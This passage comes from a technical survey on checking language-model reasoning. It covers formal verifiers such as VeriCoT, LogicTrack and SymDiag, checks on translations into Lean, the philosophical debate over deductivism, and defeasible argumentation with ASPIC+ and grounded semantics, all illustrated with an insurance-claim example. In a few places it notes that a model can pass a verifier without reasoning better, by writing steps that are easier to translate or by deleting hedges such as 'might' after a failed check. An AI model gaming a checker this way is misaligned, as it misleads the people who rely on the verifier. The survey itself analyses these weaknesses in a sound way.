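The conversion uses two models. The first reads only the original question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. The second then reads the rationale and translates it. Zhong and colleagues separate these jobs because a translator that has read a faulty rationale may leave out a constraint that the rationale breaks. If the insurer's model had ignored the 30-day limit, for example, the limit would still be on the first model's list. The separation protects less against invented assumptions, because the translator is instructed to add any further assumptions it finds in the rationale.

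A program then checks that no step relies on a later one, recalculates the COMPUTE steps, and tests any constraint that the translator has written as a formula, such as "the total must not exceed 100". A model judge handles the remaining constraints and the other three types of step. For a DEDUCE step, it judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises by the given pattern. This is a narrower task than judging a whole rationale, but it doesn't produce a proof. For S3 and S5, the judge must also choose what counts as following. If any check fails, the first model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

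The table gives the percentage of correct answers when one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, did every job. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to check its own draft.

| Task | No verification | Natural Program | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 |
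| Working out family relationships | 36.0 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

The planning result is the most convincing because it comes from 300 trials. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, and VeryTrace solved only one more than Chain-of-Verification. Two weaker models also improved, one of them from 3.3% to 26.7% in mathematics, but the stronger Qwen model checked their work, which may explain some of the gain.

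Zhong and colleagues also replaced the mechanical checks with model judges. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems, but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest. On family relationships it fell only slightly, from 69.4% to 67.9%. This fits with how little there was to calculate in the family problems, where a program could do only 2.8% of the checks on COMPUTE steps, compared with 80.7% in mathematics. Merging the two stages of conversion lowered accuracy in mathematics and planning but slightly raised it for family relationships.

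These figures measure answers after repair, so they are only indirect evidence about the verifier. A separate test used school mathematics solutions whose errors were already known. VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones, even though school mathematics suits it well.

### Checking during generation and finding counterexamples

A verifier can also check each step before the model writes the next one. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, prefer this to checking a finished answer, as VeriCoT and similar systems do, because an early error can spoil everything that follows. In their system, the model states each step's premises, any background knowledge it uses and the conclusion. Another model translates the step, and a solver applies the refutation test. The step then receives a score:

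score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and the premises are consistent with each other, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if it proves the opposite or the translation is unusable. If the solver proves neither, the step receives partial credit, because it may be a good step that the solver can't handle. When the score is too low, the model receives a short account of the failure and rewrites the step.

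Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of problems. On SARA, a set of questions about tax law, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that the solver could not verify fell from 32.6% to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 60.3% to 73.2%. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5's share of unverified steps rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, and its accuracy fell slightly. Across all the models and problem sets, 133 of 168 comparisons favoured LogicTrack.

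The increase in verified steps is weaker evidence of better reasoning than the increase in correct answers is. The solver that counts the verified steps also determines which steps are sent back, so a model could score higher by writing steps that are easier to translate, without improving its reasoning.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of failed proofs. When the premises can be true and the conclusion false, the system returns a situation in which this happens. For S6 without its payment rule, this would be a leak that is sudden, covered and in time but that the insurer need not pay for. Such a counterexample gives the model more information than a low score because it shows what is missing, not only that something is wrong.

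A counterexample may also result from a bad translation rather than a flaw in the reasoning. To tell the two apart, SymDiag translates the reasoning twice, once directly and once from a stricter restatement that makes hidden assumptions explicit. If the two versions disagree, or the failure disappears after a harmless change of wording, the system attributes the failure to the translation, and otherwise to the reasoning.

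Cui and colleagues tested SymDiag on 240 rationales that people had checked by hand. They call the faulty ones "unfaithful", meaning incorrect. SymDiag scored 70.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and did better than model judges and systems that give only a numerical score. Its score fell when they removed the comparison between translations, and fell most when they removed the solver's checks on individual steps.

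Repeated rounds of feedback reduced syntax errors in the translated formulas from 20.1% of cases to almost none. That count excludes well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, and comparing two translations may also miss these if both contain the same misreading.

### When the formula does not match the sentence

A proof shows that a formula holds, but it doesn't check that the formula was translated correctly from the original sentence. Suppose the translator writes the time limit in S2 as c − f < 30 instead of c − f ≤ 30. The solver still proves S2, because 25 days satisfies both versions. But the formula misstates the policy's rule and would wrongly exclude a claim made on 2 April for damage found on 3 March, exactly 30 days earlier.

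Asking a model to rate the translation is a weak safeguard. Zhong and colleagues had a model score the accuracy of VeryTrace's translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier reached the right verdict and only slightly lower, 7.55, when it reached the wrong one.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines three kinds of check on translations of mathematics into Lean. One is a *semantic* check, which compares meanings. One model compares the formula directly with the original. Another translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and a judge compares this back-translation with the original. For the faulty time limit, the back-translation should read "fewer than 30 days", and a careful judge could notice the error.

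A *numerical* check puts numbers into the formula to test whether the stated relation holds. For S2, we could try several pairs of dates and compare the formula's results with the policy. Only a gap of exactly 30 days would expose the error, so dates 10 or 40 days apart would miss it. Mei and Douglas acknowledge that their check can miss an error that affects only isolated points.

A *vacuity* check looks for proofs that succeed for an empty reason, most importantly because the premises contradict each other. If no situation makes Φ true, then no situation makes Φ ∪ {¬q} true either, for any q, so the solver will "prove" any conclusion. This can easily happen in a mixed rationale. For example, a translator might take Sudden from the plumber's report and Gradual from the photograph of the stain, enter both as facts, and add that no leak is both. The solver will then prove both that the insurer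 should pay and that it should not. Contradictory translations caused 41 of the 52 wrong relabellings that Canoğlu and Qara found.

Running the solver on the premises alone exposes the contradiction, and LogicTrack includes this test. Mei and Douglas test an existing proof by replacing its conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on what it was supposed to prove.

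Mei and Douglas devised the vacuity check after finding a vacuous proof in their own work. A mathematical handbook lists a function's zeros in one region of the plane in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean version also required a complete list, but ordered the zeros from left to right. No such list can exist, because there are zeros arbitrarily close to the region's left edge, so whichever zero comes first, another lies further left. The premises were therefore contradictory, and the proof that Lean accepted did nothing to establish the handbook's claim. Every model judge that Mei and Douglas tried approved the translation, and only the vacuity check caught the mistake.

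They tested the three checks together on three labelled collections of translations. Of the translations the checks accepted, 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% were wrong, compared with 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% when GPT-5.5 judged the translations alone. But the checks also raised more false alarms, flagging 45.1%, 38.4% and 14.7% of the translations labelled correct, compared with 17.6%, 11.4% and 8.0% for GPT-5.5. Some of those labels were wrong, so the true false alarm rates are somewhat lower.

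The numerical check also found errors in the original mathematics. One statement implied that a single constant C satisfies z ≤ C × z² for every z between 0 and 1. Dividing both sides by z² gives C ≥ 1/z, and 1/z grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no constant is large enough. The Lean formula accurately translated this false statement, so the model judges, which compared the two, found no differences.

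These checks are harder to apply to ordinary language. A numerical check can test the time limit in S2, and a solver can test whether the premises of S6 contradict each other. But neither can show whether Covered has the same meaning as "covered" in the policy, so a person or a model still has to compare the formula with the policy's wording.

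## Turning an informal step into a deduction by adding a premise

The solver passed S6 only after we added the payment rule as a bridging premise, an unstated premise that makes the conclusion follow deductively. Adding "if P, then C" makes any step from premises P to a conclusion C valid. This suggests checking informal steps by adding a bridging premise, proving the step, and then judging the premise.

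Adding a premise works well for S6, because a clerk can look in the policy for the payment rule. It would help with S3 only if we could find a premise easier to judge than S3 itself.

### How VeriCoT supplies the premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, automate the strategy. Their system, VeriCoT, goes through a rationale in order and keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. For each step it does the following:

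1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary if it needs them.
2. A solver tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step.
3. If they don't, the solver tests whether they entail it.
4. If they do neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with the accepted formulas, and the solver tests whether the rest are enough to prove the step.
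5. As an option, a model judge assesses the new premises. It checks whether the document supports a premise taken from it, and whether a common-sense premise is acceptable in context.

A step that fails at the first stage is *untranslatable*, one that fails at the second is *contradictory*, and one that still has no proof after the fourth is *ungrounded*. Up to that point, a new premise only has to be consistent with the accepted formulas and strong enough to prove the step. It can be false, so the judge is important.

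In the paper's main example, a child qualifies for benefits if he or she is under 21 and lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model's rationale has four steps:

- *Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob.* The system takes an identical premise from the question.
- *Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.* Nothing accepted so far connects ages with birth years, so the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows.
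- *A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.* The rule in the document covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower rule.
- *Charlie qualifies.* This follows from the earlier steps without any new premise.

Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the system would have reported a contradiction. But the added premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with his being 15, so the step would be ungrounded unless the system also added a premise about his minimum age. The verdict can therefore depend on which premises the system adds.

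The paper also gives an actual failure of each kind. In a logic puzzle, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but stated along the way that the only eating in the puzzle was the mouse eating a tiger. VeriCoT found no support for this statement and labeled it ungrounded. The puzzle actually contradicts the statement, because a rabbit also eats a dog. The solver did not detect the contradiction because it had only the premises that the steps so far had needed.

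The contradictory case was about whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The system had accepted that these pores admit only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and that therapeutic macromolecules are heavier. It therefore rejected the model's conclusion that such macromolecules pass through. The model then rewrote its rationale to focus on one type of pore, Cx43, and the system accepted the new version.

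The formulas for the new version still have the same problem. They include the claims that Cx43 pores are hemichannels, that hemichannels admit nothing above 1,000 daltons, that macromolecules are heavier than that, and that macromolecules pass through Cx43 pores. If any Cx43 pores exist, as the rationale claims, these claims can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. The solver allows this, so it finds no contradiction, although the source text is partly about delivering macromolecules.

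The untranslatable step came from a tax case in which the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formal language could not express "might", and the model passed on its second attempt by leaving the step out. The step was unnecessary there, but in a mixed rationale, words such as "might", "normally" and "probably" show how strongly a step is asserted. A system that cannot translate these words encourages the model to delete them.

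In the same tax case, the model claimed that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labour. To support this step, the system added a "common-sense" premise that the section covers anyone who does agricultural labour. This premise has the same formula as the step. In the example of Charlie's birth year, a premise identical to the step was harmless because it came from the question. Here the premise gives the step no support, because common sense does not determine what a tax statute covers.

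### What a pass measures

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on rationales that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for three sets of questions: ProofWriter (puzzles with stated facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions about research abstracts) and SARA (tax questions). All figures are percentages, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
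| Rationales that passed without added premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Right answers among rationales that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Right answers among all rationales | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Right answers among rationales that failed | 61 | 80 | 79 |

Ordinary explanations leave out so much that, without added premises, almost none pass a solver's check, even on puzzles that supply every fact and rule.

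The third row, which the paper calls "precision", measures how often approved rationales had the right final answer. The 94.1% for puzzles therefore doesn't show how many of the approved rationales contained good reasoning. The mouse and connexin rationales had right answers when VeriCoT rejected them.

A pass predicts right answers much better on the puzzles than elsewhere. On BioASQ, rationales that passed led to right answers only about four percentage points more often than those that failed. Since fewer than 90 passed, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

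The evidence about the premises comes from the model judge, which scored the acceptability of common-sense premises at 90.5 out of 100 on ProofWriter, 93.0 on BioASQ and 83.9 on SARA. These scores are encouraging, but any model judge can be wrong, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee that its premises are correct.

They also returned failed rationales to the model with an explanation of what had gone wrong. Without the judge's feedback, this raised pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2% but had little effect on the answers. The share of right answers fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA.

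A pass can mean even less when the model that writes the explanation also supplies the rule. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to name the fallacies in 107 statements about climate change and explain their choices. Its system translated each explanation into Lean, and another model repaired the code if Lean rejected it. On average, Lean accepted 36.7% of the translations at first and 98.65% after up to four repairs.

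One of the statements was that very strange things are happening on planet Earth. A model might call this a faulty generalisation because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. In Lean, this explanation becomes a rule and a set of assumptions. The rule is that any unspecific claim that draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence is a faulty generalisation. The assumptions are that this claim is unspecific, its conclusion is broad and its evidence is vague. The proof only has to apply the rule to the assumptions, so it could hardly fail. Huang and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the label follows from the encoded premises.

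For most models, over 90% of the predicted labels came with an explanation that compiled, but only 18% to 23% also matched the label human annotators chose. GPT-5 had the highest compile rate, 97.6%, and one of the lowest rates of agreement, 17.9%.

The human labels are not always a good standard. Annotators found a fallacy in a plain statement that someone now works for an institute in Canberra, while 14 of the 15 models reasonably found none. But the labels also varied widely. The median disagreement among the models and annotators was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means identical sets of labels and 1 means no labels in common. Some statements do contain several fallacies, but a test that passes nearly every explanation does little to help choose between explanations.

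### The case for treating every argument as a deduction

Philosophers debated this strategy long before anyone automated it. *Deductivism* is the view that we should treat every ordinary argument as a deduction, adding unstated premises where necessary. Groarke (2002), in *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument*, defends a version whose reasoning we can set out as follows:

1. Anyone who concludes C from P is committed to "if P, then C", because they could not draw the conclusion while rejecting it.
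2. When we assess an argument, we may add a premise to which the arguer is committed.
3. With "if P, then C" added, the argument is deductively valid.
4. A good argument is a valid argument with acceptable premises.
5. So we can assess any argument by adding the missing premise and asking whether all the premises are acceptable.

Groarke adds the premise "if P, then C" only when the context doesn't suggest a more informative one. He asks for premises that are acceptable rather than certain, because everyday arguments often rest on premises that are only plausible.

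If he is right, a checker would not need to sort steps by kind, which both models and people find difficult. It could treat S3 as a deduction and any doubt about it as doubt about a premise. The method also exposes hidden assumptions, which is why the philosopher Robert Ennis, quoted in Shecaira's *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction* (2018), valued it. Ennis did not claim that every argument really is a deduction.

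Premise 3 is true, but it makes validity very easy to achieve. Groarke discusses the argument "Roses are red, violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue", which becomes valid once we add the premise "If roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue". He blames the absurd premise. His position is consistent, but validity then no longer separates good arguments from bad ones. *The Problem of Missing Premises* observes that the number of fallacies we find depends on how freely we add premises.

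An added premise can overstate what people mean. In *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, Bermejo-Luque (2020) considers someone who sees John's car outside his house and concludes that he is at home. The argument is good if it means that John is *presumably* at home, but bad if it means that he must be. A deductivist can include the qualification in the added premise, as in "if his car is there, then presumably he is at home". Bermejo-Luque points out that deductivists can always do this, which makes deductivism hard to refute, but that it blurs the distinction between monotonic and non-monotonic inference.

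The usual objection to premise 2 comes from Lewis Carroll, who argued in 1895 that the link between premises and conclusion is not a further premise. If we had to add "if P, then C" before we could infer C from P, we would seem to need another premise to infer C from P and "if P, then C", and so on without end. Bermejo-Luque accepts the reply that an assessor may still write the link down as a premise if this helps tell good inferences from bad ones.

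Premise 4 is the most doubtful. In *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, Godden (2005) argues that deduction is not the right standard for every argument, and that we should reconstruct an argument as deductive only if the arguer is aiming at that standard or ought to be. S6 meets this condition because it applies a contract's rule to a case. S3 probably does not, because nobody should expect a plumber's report to rule out every other possibility.

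These objections count against the claim that all good arguments are deductions, but they do not rule out adding premises when checking an argument. Bermejo-Luque considers this harmless if it is only a method of assessment. Whether it helps has to be judged case by case.

### Finding a premise for S3

S3 goes from "the plumber says that the pipe burst suddenly" to "it did". These are the obvious candidates for a bridging premise:

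| Added premise | Does S3 now follow? | Is the premise acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever a plumber reports is true. | Yes | No, because plumbers make mistakes. |
| Plumbers are normally right. | No, because this could be an exception. | Yes |
| If this plumber says it burst suddenly, it did. | Yes | Only if S3 was acceptable already. |

The first premise would make the step a valid deduction, but it is false. The second is true but too weak to make the step valid. The third restates S3, so judging it means judging S3 again.

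Groarke's treatment of testimony is closest to the third. He takes the argument that someone must be guilty because witnesses saw him commit the crime, and adds the premise that the witnesses are telling the truth. The argument is then as strong as that premise is acceptable, which depends on how many witnesses there are and how reliable they seem. For S3, the added premise would be that the plumber's report is correct. This is useful because it directs attention to the plumber, but we still have to decide how far to trust him, which was the original difficulty with S3.

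Putting "presumably" into the premise does not solve the problem either. From "if a plumber says so, presumably it did", we can deduce that the pipe presumably burst suddenly. But S6 requires that the leak *was* sudden, and getting there from "presumably sudden" still takes an informal step. And because deduction is monotonic, "presumably it burst suddenly" would still follow after the photograph of the old stain turned up, unless we rejected a premise that had seemed reasonable.

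If VeriCoT checked S3, it might well add the first premise as common sense. A strict judge would reject that premise and leave a reasonable step ungrounded, while a lenient judge would accept it as approximately true and so treat a rule with exceptions as universal. Kirkpatrick and Sterken often found this mistake in models.

Shecaira suggests looking for a narrower premise. His example is "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted", which Groarke completes by adding "No politicians can be trusted". Few reasonable people would accept that premise, so Shecaira replaces it with a narrower one: in an election year, we can't trust a politician's optimistic prediction about a problem his party vowed to solve. He prefers such strict rules to ones containing "generally" or "probably", because someone who says only that politicians are generally dishonest can dismiss every honest one as an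 exception.

For S3, a narrower premise might be that a plumber who says a pipe burst suddenly is right if he inspected it soon afterwards, found a clean break and has no stake in the insurance claim. The insurer can then check the file for these three things. But the premise is still not strictly true, since a careful and honest plumber can misread a break. Shecaira concedes that new cases may falsify even a carefully drafted rule. He accepts this because he wants rules that people can argue about productively, but a proof of S3 needs a true one.

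### Two replies and what they concede

A deductivist can make the exceptions part of the rule:

(Reported ∧ ¬Abnormal) → Sudden

The rule is that if the plumber reports a sudden burst and nothing about the case is abnormal, the burst was sudden. Adding the premise ¬Abnormal makes S3 valid. When the photograph arrives, it is sensible to give up ¬Abnormal and keep both the rule and the fact that the plumber made his report.

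The reply works only if we can say what "abnormal" means. If it covers every circumstance in which the report would be wrong, then ¬Abnormal means that the report is right, and adding it only restates the step. If it covers only listed circumstances, such as an old stain or a plumber who never saw the pipe, the rule is false whenever something unlisted makes the report wrong. Even with a good list, we would usually accept ¬Abnormal because we had found no sign of trouble, which is itself a defeasible inference. The defeasible part of S3 is therefore still there, although it now has a label that a checker can look for.

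The other reply is that people often revise their premises, and that the photograph does the same thing here as a green apple does to "all apples are red". The deduction stays valid, but we now have a reason to reject the premise that the plumber's report is correct. Groarke's approach allows for this, because a premise can become less acceptable as circumstances change. It also allows for good arguments on both sides. In his example, two credible witnesses, Louis and Paula, accuse different people, and each accusation rests on a valid argument with plausible premises.

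Such a conflict is a serious problem for a program, because a solver can prove anything from contradictory premises. Deduction shows only that the premises cannot all be true, so someone has to decide which one to drop. That decision is also non-monotonic, meaning that new evidence can undo a conclusion. Before anyone added the photograph, the file supported the conclusion that the leak was sudden, but afterwards it may not. Under this reply, each proof stays deductive because whoever chooses the premises does the defeasible reasoning.

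VeriCoT makes that choice partly by the order of the steps. Suppose it has accepted S3 and the rule that no leak is both sudden and gradual. If a later step cites the stain and concludes that the leak was gradual, the system will mark that step as contradictory, even if the photograph is better evidence than the plumber's word. If no step mentions the stain, the check may never include the photograph, because the system searches for premises that support a step, not for facts that count against it.

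## Checking defeasible steps by looking for what would defeat them

VeriCoT looks for premises that would turn S3 into a deduction. A checker can instead accept that S3 is defeasible and look for facts that count against it.

Once someone has listed the arguments and the objections to them, a program can calculate which conclusions remain undefeated. Finding the objections is harder, and the usual aid is a list of questions suited to the kind of argument.

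### Three ways to attack a step

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion in this case. ASPIC+, which builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules, includes both and adds *undermining*, an attack on a premise.

We can write S3 as a named rule, with a double arrow to show that it allows exceptions:

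r: Reported ⇒ Sudden

| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | The premise, Reported | The report in the file is about the flat next door. |
| Rebutting | The conclusion, Sudden | An old stain under the pipe suggests that the leak was gradual. |
| Undercutting | The link, r | The plumber came after the repair, so he never saw the break. |

A mended pipe looks much the same whether it burst or dripped for a year, so the late visit makes the plumber's word weak evidence either way. It does not suggest that the leak was gradual. This matters to the insurer because the stain is evidence for an exclusion in the policy, while the late visit only removes one piece of evidence for the claim. If the late visit is the only problem, S4 still makes a sudden leak about 86% likely.

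Undermining also works against deductions. For example, S2 fails if the customer really found the damage in February. But rebutting and undercutting work only against defeasible rules, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a deductively valid step has to reject one of its premises.

### Calculating which arguments survive

An objection can meet an objection of its own. Suppose the insurer's records show that an earlier leak left the stain. The file might then contain these arguments:

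- A: The plumber reported a sudden burst, so the leak was sudden.
- B: There is an old stain under the pipe, so the leak was not sudden.
- C: An earlier leak left the stain, so the stain is no guide to this leak.
- D: The plumber came after the repair, so his report is no guide to how the pipe failed.

A and B rebut each other, C undercuts B, and D undercuts A. For now, assume that A and B are equally strong and that every attack succeeds, so each attack is a *defeat*.

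*Grounded semantics*, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, settles such disputes using only the list of which arguments defeat which. It accepts every argument that has no defeaters and rejects every argument that an accepted one defeats. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided.

In symbols, let E be a set of arguments. Then

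F(E) = {X : for every Y that defeats X, some Z in E defeats Y}.

F(E) contains every argument whose defeaters are all defeated by members of E. We start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly until the result stops growing. The final set is the *grounded extension*.

With A, B and C in the file, the calculation is short:

- F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no defeaters.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because A's only defeater is B, and C defeats B.
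- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the calculation stops.

B stays out because C defeats it and nothing defeats C. This *reinstates* A, which B had put in doubt. The table shows how the verdicts change as the file grows.

| Arguments in the file | "The leak was sudden" | "The leak was not sudden" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Justified | No argument |
| A, B | Undecided | Undecided |
| A, B, C | Justified | Overruled |
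| A, B, C, D | Overruled | Overruled |

In the last row, C and D have no defeaters, so they eliminate B and A. A claim is *overruled* when every argument for it is defeated, but it may still be true. Here the insurer has no usable argument on either side. S6 relies on A, so the argument for paying is defeated too, even though S6 is still a valid deduction.

Grounded semantics is cautious. If A and B attack each other and are the only arguments, it accepts neither, whereas under some other semantics we work out what would follow from accepting each one in turn.

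### When one argument is stronger

Evidence is rarely equally strong on both sides, so ASPIC+ uses a ranking of premises and rules to decide whether a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds. The attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Rankings can be based on specificity, so that the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds. The ranking does not affect undercutting attacks, so the late visit defeats S3 however highly we rate plumbers.

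An argument may use several rules, so ranking the rules does not settle how to rank whole arguments. Suppose the plumber's report is missing and the customer only remembers what the plumber said. The argument for a sudden leak now has two defeasible steps. The customer remembers the plumber calling the burst sudden, so the plumber did call it sudden, so it was sudden. The argument against has one step, from the stain. Suppose also that the starting facts are certain and that we trust the plumber's judgement most, the stain next and the customer's memory least.

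The *last-link* principle compares the final defeasible rule in each argument. The plumber's judgement outranks the stain, so the argument for a sudden leak wins. The *weakest-link* principle compares the rules throughout each argument, and the same argument loses because it relies on the customer's memory, which ranks below the stain. Weakest-link seems better here, because the plumber's expertise cannot make up for doubt about what he said.

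Even weakest-link needs a method of comparing sets of rules. The result above uses the *elitist* method, which ranks a set lower if one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set. The *democratic* method ranks a set lower if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other. The democratic method reverses the result, because the stain is the only rule on its side and is weaker than the plumber's judgement. A checker should state which method it uses, because the two can produce opposite verdicts from the same evidence and the same ranking of rules.

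### Why mixing strict and defeasible rules needs care

In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud showed that a sensible-looking set of rules can lead to absurd results. John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Two strict rules say that a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not:

Ring ⇒ Married, Married → HasWife

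OutLate ⇒ Bachelor, Bachelor → ¬HasWife

The two guesses obviously conflict, but a program using only these rules won't detect it. No rule concludes that John is not married or that he is not a bachelor, so nothing attacks either guess. HasWife and ¬HasWife contradict each other, but each comes from a strict rule, and ASPIC+ allows rebuttals only against the conclusions of defeasible rules. Since there are no attacks, grounded semantics accepts that John is married, is a bachelor, has a wife and has no wife.

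The usual remedy is to add the *transposition* of each strict rule, which reverses it and negates both sides. From the two rules above we get:

¬HasWife → ¬Married

HasWife → ¬Bachelor

The argument that John is a bachelor now leads to ¬HasWife and then to ¬Married, which rebuts the guess from the ring that he is married. The argument that he is married rebuts the guess from his late nights in the same way. If the guesses are equally strong, both become undecided.

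The same thing could happen in the insurance case if a translator wrote Reported ⇒ Burst and Stain ⇒ Seepage, with strict rules that a burst is sudden and seepage is not. Without the transposed rules, the program would accept both causes and conclude that the leak was both sudden and not sudden.

### How well language models do these calculations

A program can calculate the verdicts exactly, so it can grade a language model's answers. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a set of 1,440 problems. The set covers twelve tasks, each with fifteen levels, two link principles and two methods of comparing sets, with two problems for every combination. Eleven of the tasks use grounded semantics.

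Six tasks test formalisation and analysis. For example, the model may have to label claims as justified, overruled or undecided, or find every point where the support for a claim fails. In the other six, the model must change a set of rules and facts to produce a required result, such as overruling a claim that was justified. The engine runs the altered version and checks the outcome, so it can accept solutions that the problem's designers did not think of.

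Deveci and colleagues also checked the engine against a separately written program, which agreed with it on every claim's grounded status in 11,400 evaluations. Neither program adds transposed rules for the model, because the benchmark uses strict rules exactly as written. In the construction tasks, an answer fails if it makes both a claim and its negation justified.

The table shows the percentage of problems that selected models solved completely, each in its best overall setting.

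| Model | All tasks | Labelling claims | Finding where support fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9 | 32.5 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 34.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score of the 18 models. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

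The task in the last column is closest to what a verifier does. The model has to name each defeated component, its defeater and the type of attack. Some problems also require it to explain why a counterattack on the defeater fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6 out of 100 on this task with partial credit but solved only 57.5% of the problems completely. A verifier needs complete answers, because one missed defeater can reverse the verdict, as argument D did.

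Most failures were mistakes of reasoning rather than format. In a sample of wrong answers to the analysis tasks, 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement, and only 6 of 11,671 were correct answers in the wrong layout. Models made more mistakes when labelling claims that depended on a longer chain or were undecided.

Many models also did worse under weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of last-link problems and 71.8% of weakest-link ones. But the two groups contain different problems, so the principle may not have caused the difference. Deveci and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, some of the same problems under both principles. Switching from weakest-link to last-link raised its score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while switching the other way had no clear effect.

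They then used the engine's marks to train Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding correct solutions and giving some credit for partly correct ones. On 1,440 new problems, its score rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain was in construction (producing a required result), which rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. Analysis (working out the state of an existing dispute) rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%, and checking a rationale depends mainly on analysis.

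Little of this improvement carried over to reasoning in ordinary language. Scores on three related tests rose by 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Belief-R tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion when it should, and the model almost never did so before or after training. These results come from a single training run.

### Whether models withdraw a defeated conclusion

A checker that recognises a defeater still has to act on it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with 900 generated conversations about things with invented names, so that models cannot rely on what they already know. Each conversation states some general rules and facts, then adds new facts one at a time. After each addition, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a particular conclusion holds. In conversations about default rules, it also labels the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening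 it or having no effect.

Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. For conclusions the model currently believed, they compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. On default rules, the gap was 94 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 67 for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type that they could test.

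Some of these gaps may come from models repeating their previous answers rather than from bias in weighing evidence. Repeating an answer is usually correct after a supporting fact but wrong after a defeating one, so a model that always did so would show a very large gap. Extra reasoning seems to help, since Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without its thinking mode and 1 point with it. But only two of the ten configurations used such reasoning, so this finding may not hold more widely.

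Some models recognised the defeater but kept the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95.4% of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right verdict on the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. The rules in these problems made clear that the defeating fact overturned the conclusion, but the word "weakened" may explain some of the gap, since a fact can weaken a case without overturning it. Similarly, a model might agree that the photograph weakens S3 and still write that the leak was sudden.

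The order of the questions also mattered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the fact's effect before asking whether the conclusion still held, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in recognising a weakening fact fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. Most models also became less accurate about the conclusion. A checker that uses a model should ask about the conclusion first, then about the effect, and investigate if the answers conflict. It could also let an engine decide whether the conclusion holds and use the model only to describe how the new fact affects the step.

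### What an engine takes as given

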